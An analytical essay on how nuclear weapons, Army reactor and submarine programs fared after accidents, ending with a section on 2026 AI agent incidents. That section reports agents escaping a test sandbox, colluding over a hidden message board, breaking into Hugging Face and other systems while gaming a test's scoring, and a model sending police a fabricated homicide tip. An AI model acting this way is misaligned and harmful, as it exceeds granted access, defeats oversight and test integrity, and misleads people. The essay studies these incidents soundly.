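In the Soviet Union, secrecy probably mattered less to the program's survival than the lack of any way to oppose it. People near Mayak could see the evacuations and the fenced-off land, but they could not vote the government out or challenge it in the press. Until the late 1980s, Soviet citizens could do little to restrict civil reactors either. The government was already closing Mayak's plutonium reactors when it acknowledged the explosion, so nobody can tell how disclosure would have affected the program while the state still needed them.

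## American nuclear weapon accidents, 1954–2007

Unlike the accidents at Windscale and Mayak, which made material for bombs, the American military's own accidents mostly involved finished weapons. *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 25 nuclear weapon accidents with Air Force aircraft between February 1950 and January 1968. Few people remember most of these. The best-known American accidents are famous partly because the country then changed how it tested, flew, built or guarded its weapons, though it's often doubtful that the accident was the main cause of the change.

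### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen device on the reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Planners had estimated 6 megatons, according to *Castle BRAVO at 70* from the National Security Archive, a research institute. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not add to the explosion.

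*The Bravo Accident* reports that 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen were significantly exposed to fallout. It attributes this to an unexpected shift in the wind, but also describes a midnight weather briefing at which the outlook worsened to "unfavorable". The task force moved its ships 50 miles further out and went ahead with the test.

Ten days later, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, announced that it had moved some people after a routine test and that all were well. The fishermen's boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, then reached Japan, where the Commission could not control what newspapers printed. Its crew had radiation sickness, and one man died that September.

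The Commission enlarged the danger zone and exploded five more devices that spring. A lasting limit came only in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) links Bravo to worldwide outrage and pressure for a test ban. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month after the accident. But Bravo explains the start of the campaign better than it explains the 1963 treaty. Over the nine years between them, people came to fear fallout from all tests, including Soviet and British ones. Scientists tested milk and children's teeth and found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 and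 started again in 1961 and 1962. The Cuban missile crisis then gave Washington and Moscow another reason to agree.

The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. After the treaty, the United States tested only underground, but it conducted about twice as many tests as it had before and did not stop until 1992. The ban removed most of the fallout, which the public had objected to, and let the weapons laboratories continue their work.

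### One switch at Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. Each bomb had several safety devices in sequence. The first was a set of pins that the crew could pull out with cords from the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the pins from one bomb.

According to a government review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), a generator supplied power as the bomb fell. Pressure switches closed, a parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. One more switch, which the crew had to set electrically from the cockpit, was still at "safe", so the bomb did not explode.

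The second bomb's parachute never opened, which interrupted its arming sequence. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned the bomb's switch indicator to "armed" but also damaged the contacts needed for detonation. Searchers never found one part, which contained enriched uranium. The government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

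Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the safety and firing systems of American nuclear weapons, later made an internal film about the crash. In it, an engineer says some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. According to the film, the same kind of switch had accidentally moved to the armed setting in about 30 incidents, which makes it hard to treat the crash as proof of a sound design.

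Local people knew about the crash at once but not about the switch. According to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In private, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told officials in January 1963 that the country had escaped one "by the slightest margin of chance". Parker Jones, a Sandia safety manager, reached a similar conclusion in a secret 1969 memo. The memo did not become public until 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a copy.

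The changes after Goldsboro were small. Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to remove the cords faster, work that had begun before the crash. The flights increased. In November 1961 the Air Force began Operation Chrome Dome, which kept about a dozen armed bombers flying each day.

### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

Airborne alert kept some bombers in the air so that they could still strike back if a surprise Soviet missile attack destroyed their airfields.

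On January 17, 1966, one of these bombers collided with a tanker while refuelling above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third landed nearly intact, and the fourth sank in the Mediterranean, where the Navy recovered it in April.

More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup. Reporters could see the search, but the United States had a policy of neither confirming nor denying where it kept nuclear weapons abroad, so press officers had to announce that they still hadn't found "the thing that is not a bomb".

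Two years later, on January 21, 1968, another B-52 was circling the American base at Thule in Greenland. Its crew was watching the base's missile-warning radar so that, if the base went silent, they could tell headquarters whether the Soviet Union had attacked or the equipment had failed. According to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland* (2026), the cabin was cold, and one of the crew had put foam cushions near a heating vent. The cushions caught fire. Six of the seven men parachuted to safety. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs, and the conventional explosive in the bombs went off and spread plutonium.

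The crash embarrassed the Danish government, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, including Greenland. In 1995 Danes learned that the prime minister in 1957 had quietly indicated to the Americans that he would not object to having them there.

Soon after the Thule crash, the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a specialist blog, points out that this was seven years after Goldsboro. The delay is hard to explain by danger alone, because Goldsboro came much closer to a nuclear explosion than Thule did.

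The leverage of foreign governments may explain part of the difference. The United States promised within days of the Palomares accident to stop flying nuclear weapons over Spain because it needed its Spanish bases, while North Carolina had no similar leverage over the Air Force.

Having substitutes for the flights probably mattered more. In 1966 McNamara had proposed ending the flights to save money, since missiles could do the same job. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected, and they compromised with him on four bombers a day. By the end of 1967, the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines built to carry nuclear missiles. The Thule crash ended a practice that the Pentagon's civilian leaders already thought unnecessary. Other bombers remained beside their runways, loaded with nuclear weapons, until 1991.

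### Safer bombs, slowly

To guard against accidents, crews kept the nuclear material for early American bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they might need it. In the late 1950s the laboratories introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear material permanently inside the explosive. These were ready at once, but any crash could now spread plutonium or, at worst, cause a nuclear explosion. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs called the risk of a nuclear explosion a "negligible factor".

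Sandia was less confident. Its 1959 safety study described the problem as "playing percentages", because a perfectly safe weapon would be useless in a war. The study also warned that after an accidental nuclear explosion, the public and foreign governments might force a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness and nuclear capability". The people who built the bombs evidently did not expect military programs to survive every accident intact, but no accident has been bad enough to show whether they were right.

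Designers solved one problem early by making bombs "one-point safe", so that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as in a crash or fire, it doesn't set off a nuclear explosion. Air Force Times' *The last flight of Hobo 28* (2017) reports that one of the Thule crew relied on this as he watched his aircraft go down. The conventional explosives in six bombs went off in the crashes at Palomares and Thule, and none produced a nuclear explosion. One-point safety did not protect against the danger at Goldsboro, where the bomb's own firing system nearly set it off in the normal way.

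According to the National Security Archive, the accidents at Palomares and Thule together led to a safety review that set a new standard. The yearly risk of an unintended nuclear explosion, in normal use or in an accident, was to be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Engineers developed better protection for the firing circuits and a conventional explosive that is much harder to set off in a crash.

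These improvements went mainly into new weapons, while old ones stayed in service. In the mid-1970s Sandia named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, including the B28 bomb, which was aboard the aircraft in both the 1966 and 1968 accidents. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some changes, but a Sandia history completed in 1987 still listed all four types as a concern. The Air Force kept the B28 in service until 1991.

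### Coded locks and the allies

Feaver (2017), a political scientist, describes nuclear command as a balance between two demands, that a weapon always work when the president orders it and that it never work otherwise. The best-known device for meeting the second demand is the permissive action link, a lock that disables a weapon until someone enters the right code.

The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons grew out of concern about custody of the weapons in Europe, not out of an accident. By the end of the 1950s, the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its European allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but at some bases this meant only one or two guards beside an ally's armed aircraft. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the sites in November and December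 1960 and then recommended the locks. The Goldsboro crash happened a few weeks after their tour.

President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the advice of his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims:

- to stop a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon
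- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle
- to make weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them

None of these relates to a crash or a fire. The program initially cost only about $23 million, and by March 1963 it had the government's highest priority.

The military disliked anything that might slow a launch, and weapons under purely American control got locks later than those shared with allies. In August 1963 the Defense Department was still postponing a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles, according to its *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Missiles on submarines had no such locks throughout the cold war. If accidents had been the main worry, it would have made more sense to start with the bombers, since they kept crashing.

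Accidents may still have helped the argument for central control. McNamara cited the Goldsboro crash in a 1963 meeting to argue against letting commanders fire nuclear weapons without asking the president. The locks also allowed the program to grow by making further deployment acceptable. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to the allies until there was a plan to lock them, according to the National Security Archive. Shipments then resumed, and by the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe.

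### Six missiles from Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew twelve cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles were supposed to carry dummy warheads, because the Air Force was collecting missiles of that type at Barksdale for disposal, but six had real nuclear warheads.

Four groups of people should have checked the missiles before take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The aircraft carried six missiles under each wing, and the officer who made the last check looked only at the side with dummy warheads. The bomber then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there noticed the six nuclear warheads on the other side. They had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing. Officers told Military Times, a newspaper group, which published the story on September 5.

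The Air Force dismissed three commanders that October, named in DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. Minot's bomber wing lost its certification for nuclear work for several months. An outside review by the Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, looked for deeper causes and made 16 recommendations. In June 2008 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. In 2009 the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under a new Global Strike Command.

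Minot is the clearest case of an accident that led to tighter custody, but it was not the only cause. In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had sent parts for nuclear missiles to Taiwan by mistake, and the inquiry into that error led directly to the dismissals in June. Gates had also been arguing with the Air Force about other matters.

Supporters of nuclear weapons also used the accident. Kristensen, in *The Minot Investigations*, calls it "a gift sent from heaven" for them, because the air force's nuclear mission had been in decline. He objects that one of the later reviews went beyond fixing the problems and promoted new weapons. Problems continued despite better organization. The Associated Press' *Nuclear Woes Began at Minot* describes a cycle of failures and recoveries at the nuclear bases in the following years.

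### How many weapons there were

The table compares the American stockpile in the year of each accident with the stockpile three years later. The numbers from 1962 on are official, and most of them are in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The earlier numbers come from a 1993 government release.

| Accident | Warheads that year | Warheads three years later | Change |
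|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 1,703 | 5,543 | +225% |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | 22,229 | 29,463 | +33% |
| Palomares, 1966 | 31,175 | 27,552 | −12% |
| Thule, 1968 | 29,561 | 25,830 | −13% |
| Minot, 2007 | 5,709 | 5,066 | −11% |

After the first two accidents the stockpile grew quickly. It peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967, the year after Palomares, and other causes explain the later decreases better than the accidents do. In the late 1960s the military was retiring old short-range and air-defence weapons. It then fitted several warheads to each new long-range missile, so the number of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union roughly doubled during the 1970s. Most of the decline from the peak came with the end of the cold war. The cuts around the time of the Minot flight in 2007 followed an order President George W. Bush gave in 2004.

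The program as a whole can therefore fairly be called "intact", but looking only at the total can miss real limits. The number of armed bombers in the air fell from about a dozen a day to none, while their warheads stayed in the stockpile.

### Luck, secrecy and learning

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, thinks the military learned much less from these accidents than it should have. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he argued that organizations with dangerous technology have strong reasons to hide their mistakes. Officers who report an error may damage their careers or their service's reputation, and secrecy makes it easy to keep quiet.

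Sagan also thought that extra safeguards could create new dangers, and Thule is one of his examples. The bomber was there to prevent a false alarm, but if its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion near the base, the radar and the bomber would have disappeared together, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) uses declassified documents and interviews with weapon designers to make a similar case. In his account, secrecy often hid safety problems from the public and from the people who could have fixed them.

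Sandia had trouble getting accident records from the armed services for its 1959 study. According to the National Security Archive (2022), William Stevens, a retired Sandia official, later wrote a history of weapon safety for specialists throughout the government. He tried to keep its classification low, but the Department of Energy made it secret, even after he had prepared a shorter version. Stevens also recalled that when Sandia called a new safety device a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

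No American accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. In the 1970s, officials decided that this record allowed them to order more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones, even though Sandia had told them that nobody could calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a severe accident.

Twenty-five accidents are too few to justify that much confidence. Suppose that each had the same chance $p$ of causing a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through all 25 without one is

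$$(1-p)^{25}$$

If $p$ were 2 percent, the chance of a clean record would be about 60 percent, even though the risk would be far too high. The record only makes values of $p$ above about 11 percent implausible. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because several of the bombs in the early accidents had no nuclear capsule inside and could not have caused a nuclear explosion.

The physical evidence at least partly supports the reply, and does so better than the statistics. One-point safety worked six times at Palomares and Thule. Sandia's engineers also kept learning, and by 1974 one of its vice presidents had told the government in writing that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement. According to Stevens, the response was "mostly delaying actions". The officials who could act on the warning saw it as a challenge to the way they managed the stockpile.

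The history of one weapon, a short-range missile carried by B-52s, supports the critics. Senior officials at the Pentagon and the Department of Energy avoided questions about its safety in the 1980s. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the laboratories' directors testified to Congress, and the Washington Post published the story. In 1990 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, banned the Air Force from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

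## The SL-1 reactor and the submarine Thresher: two military programs with different ends

Nuclear weapons are an easy case for the view that military programs survive their accidents, because the American government was never going to give them up. In the early 1960s the Army was also developing small power reactors for remote bases, and the Navy was building nuclear-powered submarines. The two programs had fatal accidents 27 months apart, and newspapers reported both. The Army's program later ended, while the Navy's grew.

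### Three deaths in Idaho

In 1954 the Defense Department told the Army to develop reactors that could heat and power bases far from any electricity grid. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shared the work. One design was for the Arctic radar stations built to detect Soviet bombers, and its prototype stood in the Idaho desert. The Army called the prototype Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One, or SL-1, to distinguish it from other small reactors the Army had built or planned, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), which now runs the site. A private contractor, Combustion Engineering, ran the reactor with a military crew.

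On the night of January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting the control rods to the machinery that moved them. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* explains that the job required someone to lift each rod about three inches by hand. The central rod came up about 20 inches. Within four milliseconds the power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts in a reactor designed for 3 megawatts. Some of the fuel vaporized, water slammed into the lid, and the 13-ton vessel jumped nine feet. All three men died.

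One rod could do this because engineers had loaded only 40 of the 59 fuel positions, which concentrated the reaction around the centre. The core had also lost about 18 percent of its boron, which also absorbs neutrons. Former operators told investigators that they knew what the central rod could do and had talked about yanking it out if the Russians ever reached their radar station.

Nobody knows why the rod moved so far. In July 1962, General Electric investigators reported that the evidence fitted only one explanation, that someone had lifted it by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Rods had been sticking in the weeks before, so someone may have pulled hard on one that was stuck. But two former operators, who had done the job about 550 times between them, had never felt a rod stick while they lifted it.

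Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) reports that the AEC's investigating board cleared the crew and blamed almost everyone else. Combustion Engineering, the contractor, had let the reactor deteriorate and kept running it, and the AEC had not made clear which of its offices should check that the reactor was safe. The contractor's project manager told Congress that the AEC had refused to pay for round-the-clock supervisors.

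### What the AEC changed

In June 1961 Robert Wilson, an AEC commissioner, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that future reactor designs would not let the movement of a single rod start a chain reaction. Engineers now call this the "one stuck rod" criterion, which requires that a reactor be able to shut down completely even if its most powerful rod is stuck all the way out.

Only one other reactor, the Army's plant at Camp Century under the Greenland ice, had the same fault. The AEC kept it shut down until engineers had modified it. The agency also questioned the owners of the country's 47 licensed reactors and tightened some of their licences. At the Idaho site, some reactors stayed shut for two years while committees reviewed their procedures, and two-page instructions grew into thick books. The government was willing to restrict its own reactors, including military ones,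 18 years before Three Mile Island led to new rules for civilian plants.

It did so under little public pressure. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the newspapers lost interest after about two weeks. Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, cited the accident in his union's campaign against a much larger reactor near Detroit, but the campaign failed. His critics replied that SL-1's building had kept in most of the radioactivity, although it was not designed to contain an accident. Even so, about 80 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, at least four times as much as at Three Mile Island, though few people lived nearby.

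### Why the Army gave up its reactors

The Army program produced eight reactors, though the Air Force owned the one in Wyoming and the Navy the one in Antarctica.

| Reactor | Place | First chain reaction | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-1 | Fort Belvoir, Virginia | April 1957 | 1973 |
| SL-1 | Idaho | August 1958 | Destroyed, January 1961 |
| PM-2A | Camp Century, Greenland | October 1960 | 1963–64 |
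| ML-1 | Idaho | March 1961 | 1964 |
| PM-1 | Sundance, Wyoming | February 1962 | 1968 |
| PM-3A | McMurdo Station, Antarctica | March 1962 | 1972 |
| SM-1A | Fort Greely, Alaska | March 1962 | 1972 |
| MH-1A | A barge in the Panama Canal Zone | January 1967 | 1976–77 |

Five of the Army's eight reactors started up after the SL-1 accident, and work on the last began only in 1963. Idaho National Laboratory finds "no apparent impact" on the Army's plans. That is a little too strong, because the Army abandoned SL-1's design. The new procedures must also have made later reactors more expensive to run, though it's hard to say by how much.

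Some of the reactors were also disappointing. ML-1 was meant to travel by truck with troops, but its welds failed and its coolant leaked. It ran for only 664 hours before the Army gave up on it. Engineers who took it apart found that heat had corroded its steel gas pipes.

The Army cancelled the development program in 1965, when the Vietnam War was using up its budget. Idaho National Laboratory reports that a nuclear plant seemed cheaper than a conventional one over its lifetime but cost far more to build, and that some economists thought the decision a false economy. They may have been right about fixed plants in places where fuel was expensive to deliver, but they were probably wrong about ML-1, since a 1964 analysis had estimated that it would cost about ten times as much as a diesel plant over ten years.

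The AEC phased out its own support in 1966 after concluding that the program was unlikely to meet its goals in a reasonable time at a reasonable cost. The existing plants kept running on less money. *Historic Army SM-1 Nuclear Plant in Photos* (American Nuclear Society, 2019) reports that the cuts steadily reduced testing at Fort Belvoir. The barge stayed in the Panama Canal Zone until 1976 (Milligan, 2024, *Deactivating a floating nuclear power plant*), and the last class of operators graduated in 1977.

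Weak military demand is hard to separate from cost, because whether a price is too high depends on the need. The Army needed electricity, and diesel generators could supply it. Camp Century was connected with a plan to hide missiles under the ice, but the military never carried it out and later abandoned the base. The Army briefly considered sending the barge to Vietnam, until the State Department ruled out anything nuclear there.

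The Army's program ended mostly because of cost and weak demand, and only in small part because of the accident. Without the accident, the Army would still have faced the same war and had the same diesel generators. The nuclear-powered bomber program ended in a similar way without a disaster like SL-1's. The Air Force and the AEC had spent about $1 billion on it since 1946 when President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, before they had built the planned aircraft.

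### The loss of the Thresher

The *Thresher* was the first of a new class of nuclear attack submarines that were fast, quiet and able to dive deep. On April 10, 1963, it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off New England. All 129 men aboard died, 17 of them civilians.

The exact cause of the *Thresher*'s sinking is unknown. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, which was as many as it could test without delaying the ship. Fourteen percent of those were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one burst and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical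 equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture froze in the air pipes and blocked them.

The flooding is disputed, because photographs of the wreck suggest that the machinery spaces had not filled with water. But the frozen air pipes and the untested joints were dangerous whichever failed first, and other submarines might have had them too. The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June it created a safety program called SUBSAFE, and in December it issued the formal certification rules.

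### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE covers the structures and systems that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan was then the admiral responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. By his account, certification goes roughly as follows:

1. The Navy writes the requirements into the contract for a new submarine or the work package for an overhaul. Only organizations that it has approved may do the work.
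2. Workers record and sign for each job, including the material they used and the results of any tests. Without this "objective quality evidence" the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is.
3. Independent reviewers check the records, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine.
4. The organization that did the work and the Navy office that supervises it both formally state that it meets the requirements.
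5. Auditors check a sample of the work and inspect some of the installed equipment. Separate audits examine the methods of shipyards, engineering offices and the Navy's own headquarters.
6. The program manager for the submarine presents all this to a senior Navy official, who decides whether it can begin sea trials. After the trials there is another review before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

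Any of three people can hold up certification at the last step until someone resolves the problem. The program manager has to deliver the submarine on time and within budget. The other two represent the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, and the safety office, which runs the audits. A program manager who is running late cannot waive a standard, because only the technical authority can approve an exception. No outside regulator takes part, so SUBSAFE depends on the Navy keeping these jobs separate.

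Certification can also lapse. Anyone who later works on a covered system must document the work and sign for it again, and the submarine needs regular inspections to keep its permission to operate without restrictions.

### The loss record and the growing fleet

The Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about thirteen more by the time Sullivan testified in October 2003. It had lost only the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the program would probably not have prevented the loss. The Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since.

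The gap is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of it. The old rate includes submarines from the First World War, and later ones would probably have been safer even without the program. The Navy was also still sending uncertified submarines, such as the *Scorpion*, to sea five years after the *Thresher* sank.

Keeping the program strict also took effort. A review in the mid-1980s, which became more urgent after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, found complacency after years of success. People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had set up the independent safety office only in 1985.

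The SUBSAFE rules were a lasting restriction and seem to have slowed construction, but they did not bring stagnation. The *Thresher* had entered service 13 months after its launch. The *Flasher*, a submarine of the same class launched in June 1963, took three years, and the *Greenling*, launched in April 1964, took more than three and a half. The Navy still finished the class, 14 submarines in all, and went on to build the next one. Its fleet of missile submarines grew from ten when the *Thresher* sank to 41 by the end of 1967.

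### Military value or military ownership?

The Army's reactor program ended while the Navy's grew, and military value explains the difference better than military ownership or the number of deaths. Both programs belonged to the armed forces, and the Navy's accident killed 43 times as many people as the Army's. The Army's reactors did a job that generators already did. A nuclear submarine can stay hidden for weeks, while a diesel one has to come up for air, and missile submarines could survive a surprise attack that destroyed bombers and airfields.

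SL-1 is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The claim is that military programs survive accidents, and the Army program carried on for years after this one. The program's later history shows that military ownership does not protect a program from budget cuts, but the claim is about the effects of accidents. The end of the airborne bomber patrols soon after the Thule crash is closer to a true counterexample.

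Two cases also can't establish that a program's survival depends on its military value. If value made no difference and every program had an even chance of surviving, the more valuable of two programs would still survive while the other ended one time in four. The programs also differed in other ways. The Navy had a working fleet and shipyards that depended on it, while several of the Army's plants were prototypes or demonstrations. Any of these differences could explain the outcome as well as military value could.

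Before the *Thresher* sank in April 1963, the Navy was already building the rest of that submarine's class and a large fleet of missile submarines. This is some evidence that the submarines were valuable, and it avoids the circular argument that they must have been valuable because the Navy kept them. The Army's reactor program, by contrast, was meant to replace equipment that already worked.

Both accidents mainly killed people who worked for the programs. Neither forced a town to evacuate or left thousands of civilians with claims against the government. The submarine program's military value may have been enough to protect it from the reaction to 129 deaths at sea, but we can infer little from this about what would happen if a valuable military program killed the same number of people in a city.

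## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the government response

Frontier AI laboratories are private companies, whereas the reactor and the submarine of the early 1960s belonged to the armed forces. In 2026, several of these laboratories had accidents in which their AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission. AI agents are systems that take actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. There are no reports of injuries, but the incidents show how governments behaved when the laboratories lost control of what they were testing.

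### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no internet access. Between July 11 and 13, the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a first account on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). It also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done.

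According to OpenAI's fuller account of August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and then entered other organizations' systems. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An unreleased research model did most of this, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

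OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. They described a secret message board on which about 700 of some 1,200 agents worked together, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13, but the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. There was a warning before Three Mile Island too, when a similar sequence of events occurred at another plant 18 months earlier.

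### Visa applications and a false tip

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Meta and Google disclosed breaches too.

Some later incidents involved governments. OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Transluce, a research laboratory, also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website by agents that probably came from OpenAI. In Australia, agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe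 i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* calls the Australian and American incidents break-ins, a stronger term than The Insider's and one that may not fit all of them.

Anthropic reported another set of incidents on October 9. One of its test models had applied for 20 American visas through a public form on the State Department's website, once in May and 19 times in August. A department official told Axios that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not hacked any department systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

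| Incident | First disclosed | By whom | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 16 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Intrusion into both companies' systems |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | July 30 | Anthropic | Intrusion into three organizations' systems |
| OpenAI agents on US agency websites | Before October 9 | OpenAI | Unintended use of public agencies' sites |
| Visa applications | October 9 | Anthropic and the State Department | 20 incomplete applications |
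| False homicide tip | October 9 | Philadelphia police and Anthropic | A false lead for detectives |

Anthropic said the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The State Department's account supports this for the visa applications. For most of the other cases, there is little evidence beyond what the companies chose to publish. Anthropic didn't name the outside organizations, partly because some of them had asked it not to. The first visa application went unreported for about five months. Nobody outside the laboratories has a complete list of such incidents, so the public record could easily leave out cases that a company missed or thought too minor to mention.

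### Misalignment or a badly built test?

The Hugging Face attack counts as misalignment because OpenAI did not intend its agents' actions, though the agents don't seem to have been hostile.

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents taking the test were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. It quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents sought a good score in a way that defeated the test's purpose.

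OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This conclusion deserves some weight, because blaming only a faulty test environment would probably have been less damaging to the company. But the agent's task was to hack, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, so the breach is less alarming than if the agent had broken into a stranger's computers after a customer asked it to book a flight.

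Flaws in the test setup played a larger part in Anthropic's July cases. If a test environment is connected to the outside world without the testers' knowledge, a model can attack a real company while doing exactly what the testers asked. Better isolation would have prevented the damage, whatever the model's aims were.

The October cases are mixed. It's hard to imagine a developer wanting a model to invent a witness statement, so the false tip looks like minor misalignment. The model could send the tip only because it had access to the live internet. Anthropic responded by restricting some types of internet access during testing, which limits the damage a model can do but doesn't make it less likely to invent things.

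If a careless test caused the incidents, officials can ask for better isolation and let development continue. But if the models are the problem, isolation protects outsiders only until the company releases them, so officials have a better reason to restrict what companies build or release.

### What the US government was already doing

President Trump's administration initially opposed AI rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits him with removing the previous administration's AI policies as soon as he returned to office, and with issuing an order in December 2025 to counter the costs of differing state laws.

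But the same document accompanied an executive order of June 2, 2026, that moved partly in the other direction. When developers share certain advanced models early with trusted partners to help them improve their cybersecurity, the order gives the government access up to 30 days before the other partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Trump had been due to sign the stronger version in late May but postponed it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. PPC Land describes the June order as the return of a safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier.

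Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order, which suggests it would burden them little. Even so, the government already wanted a closer look at new models more than a month before the Hugging Face attack.

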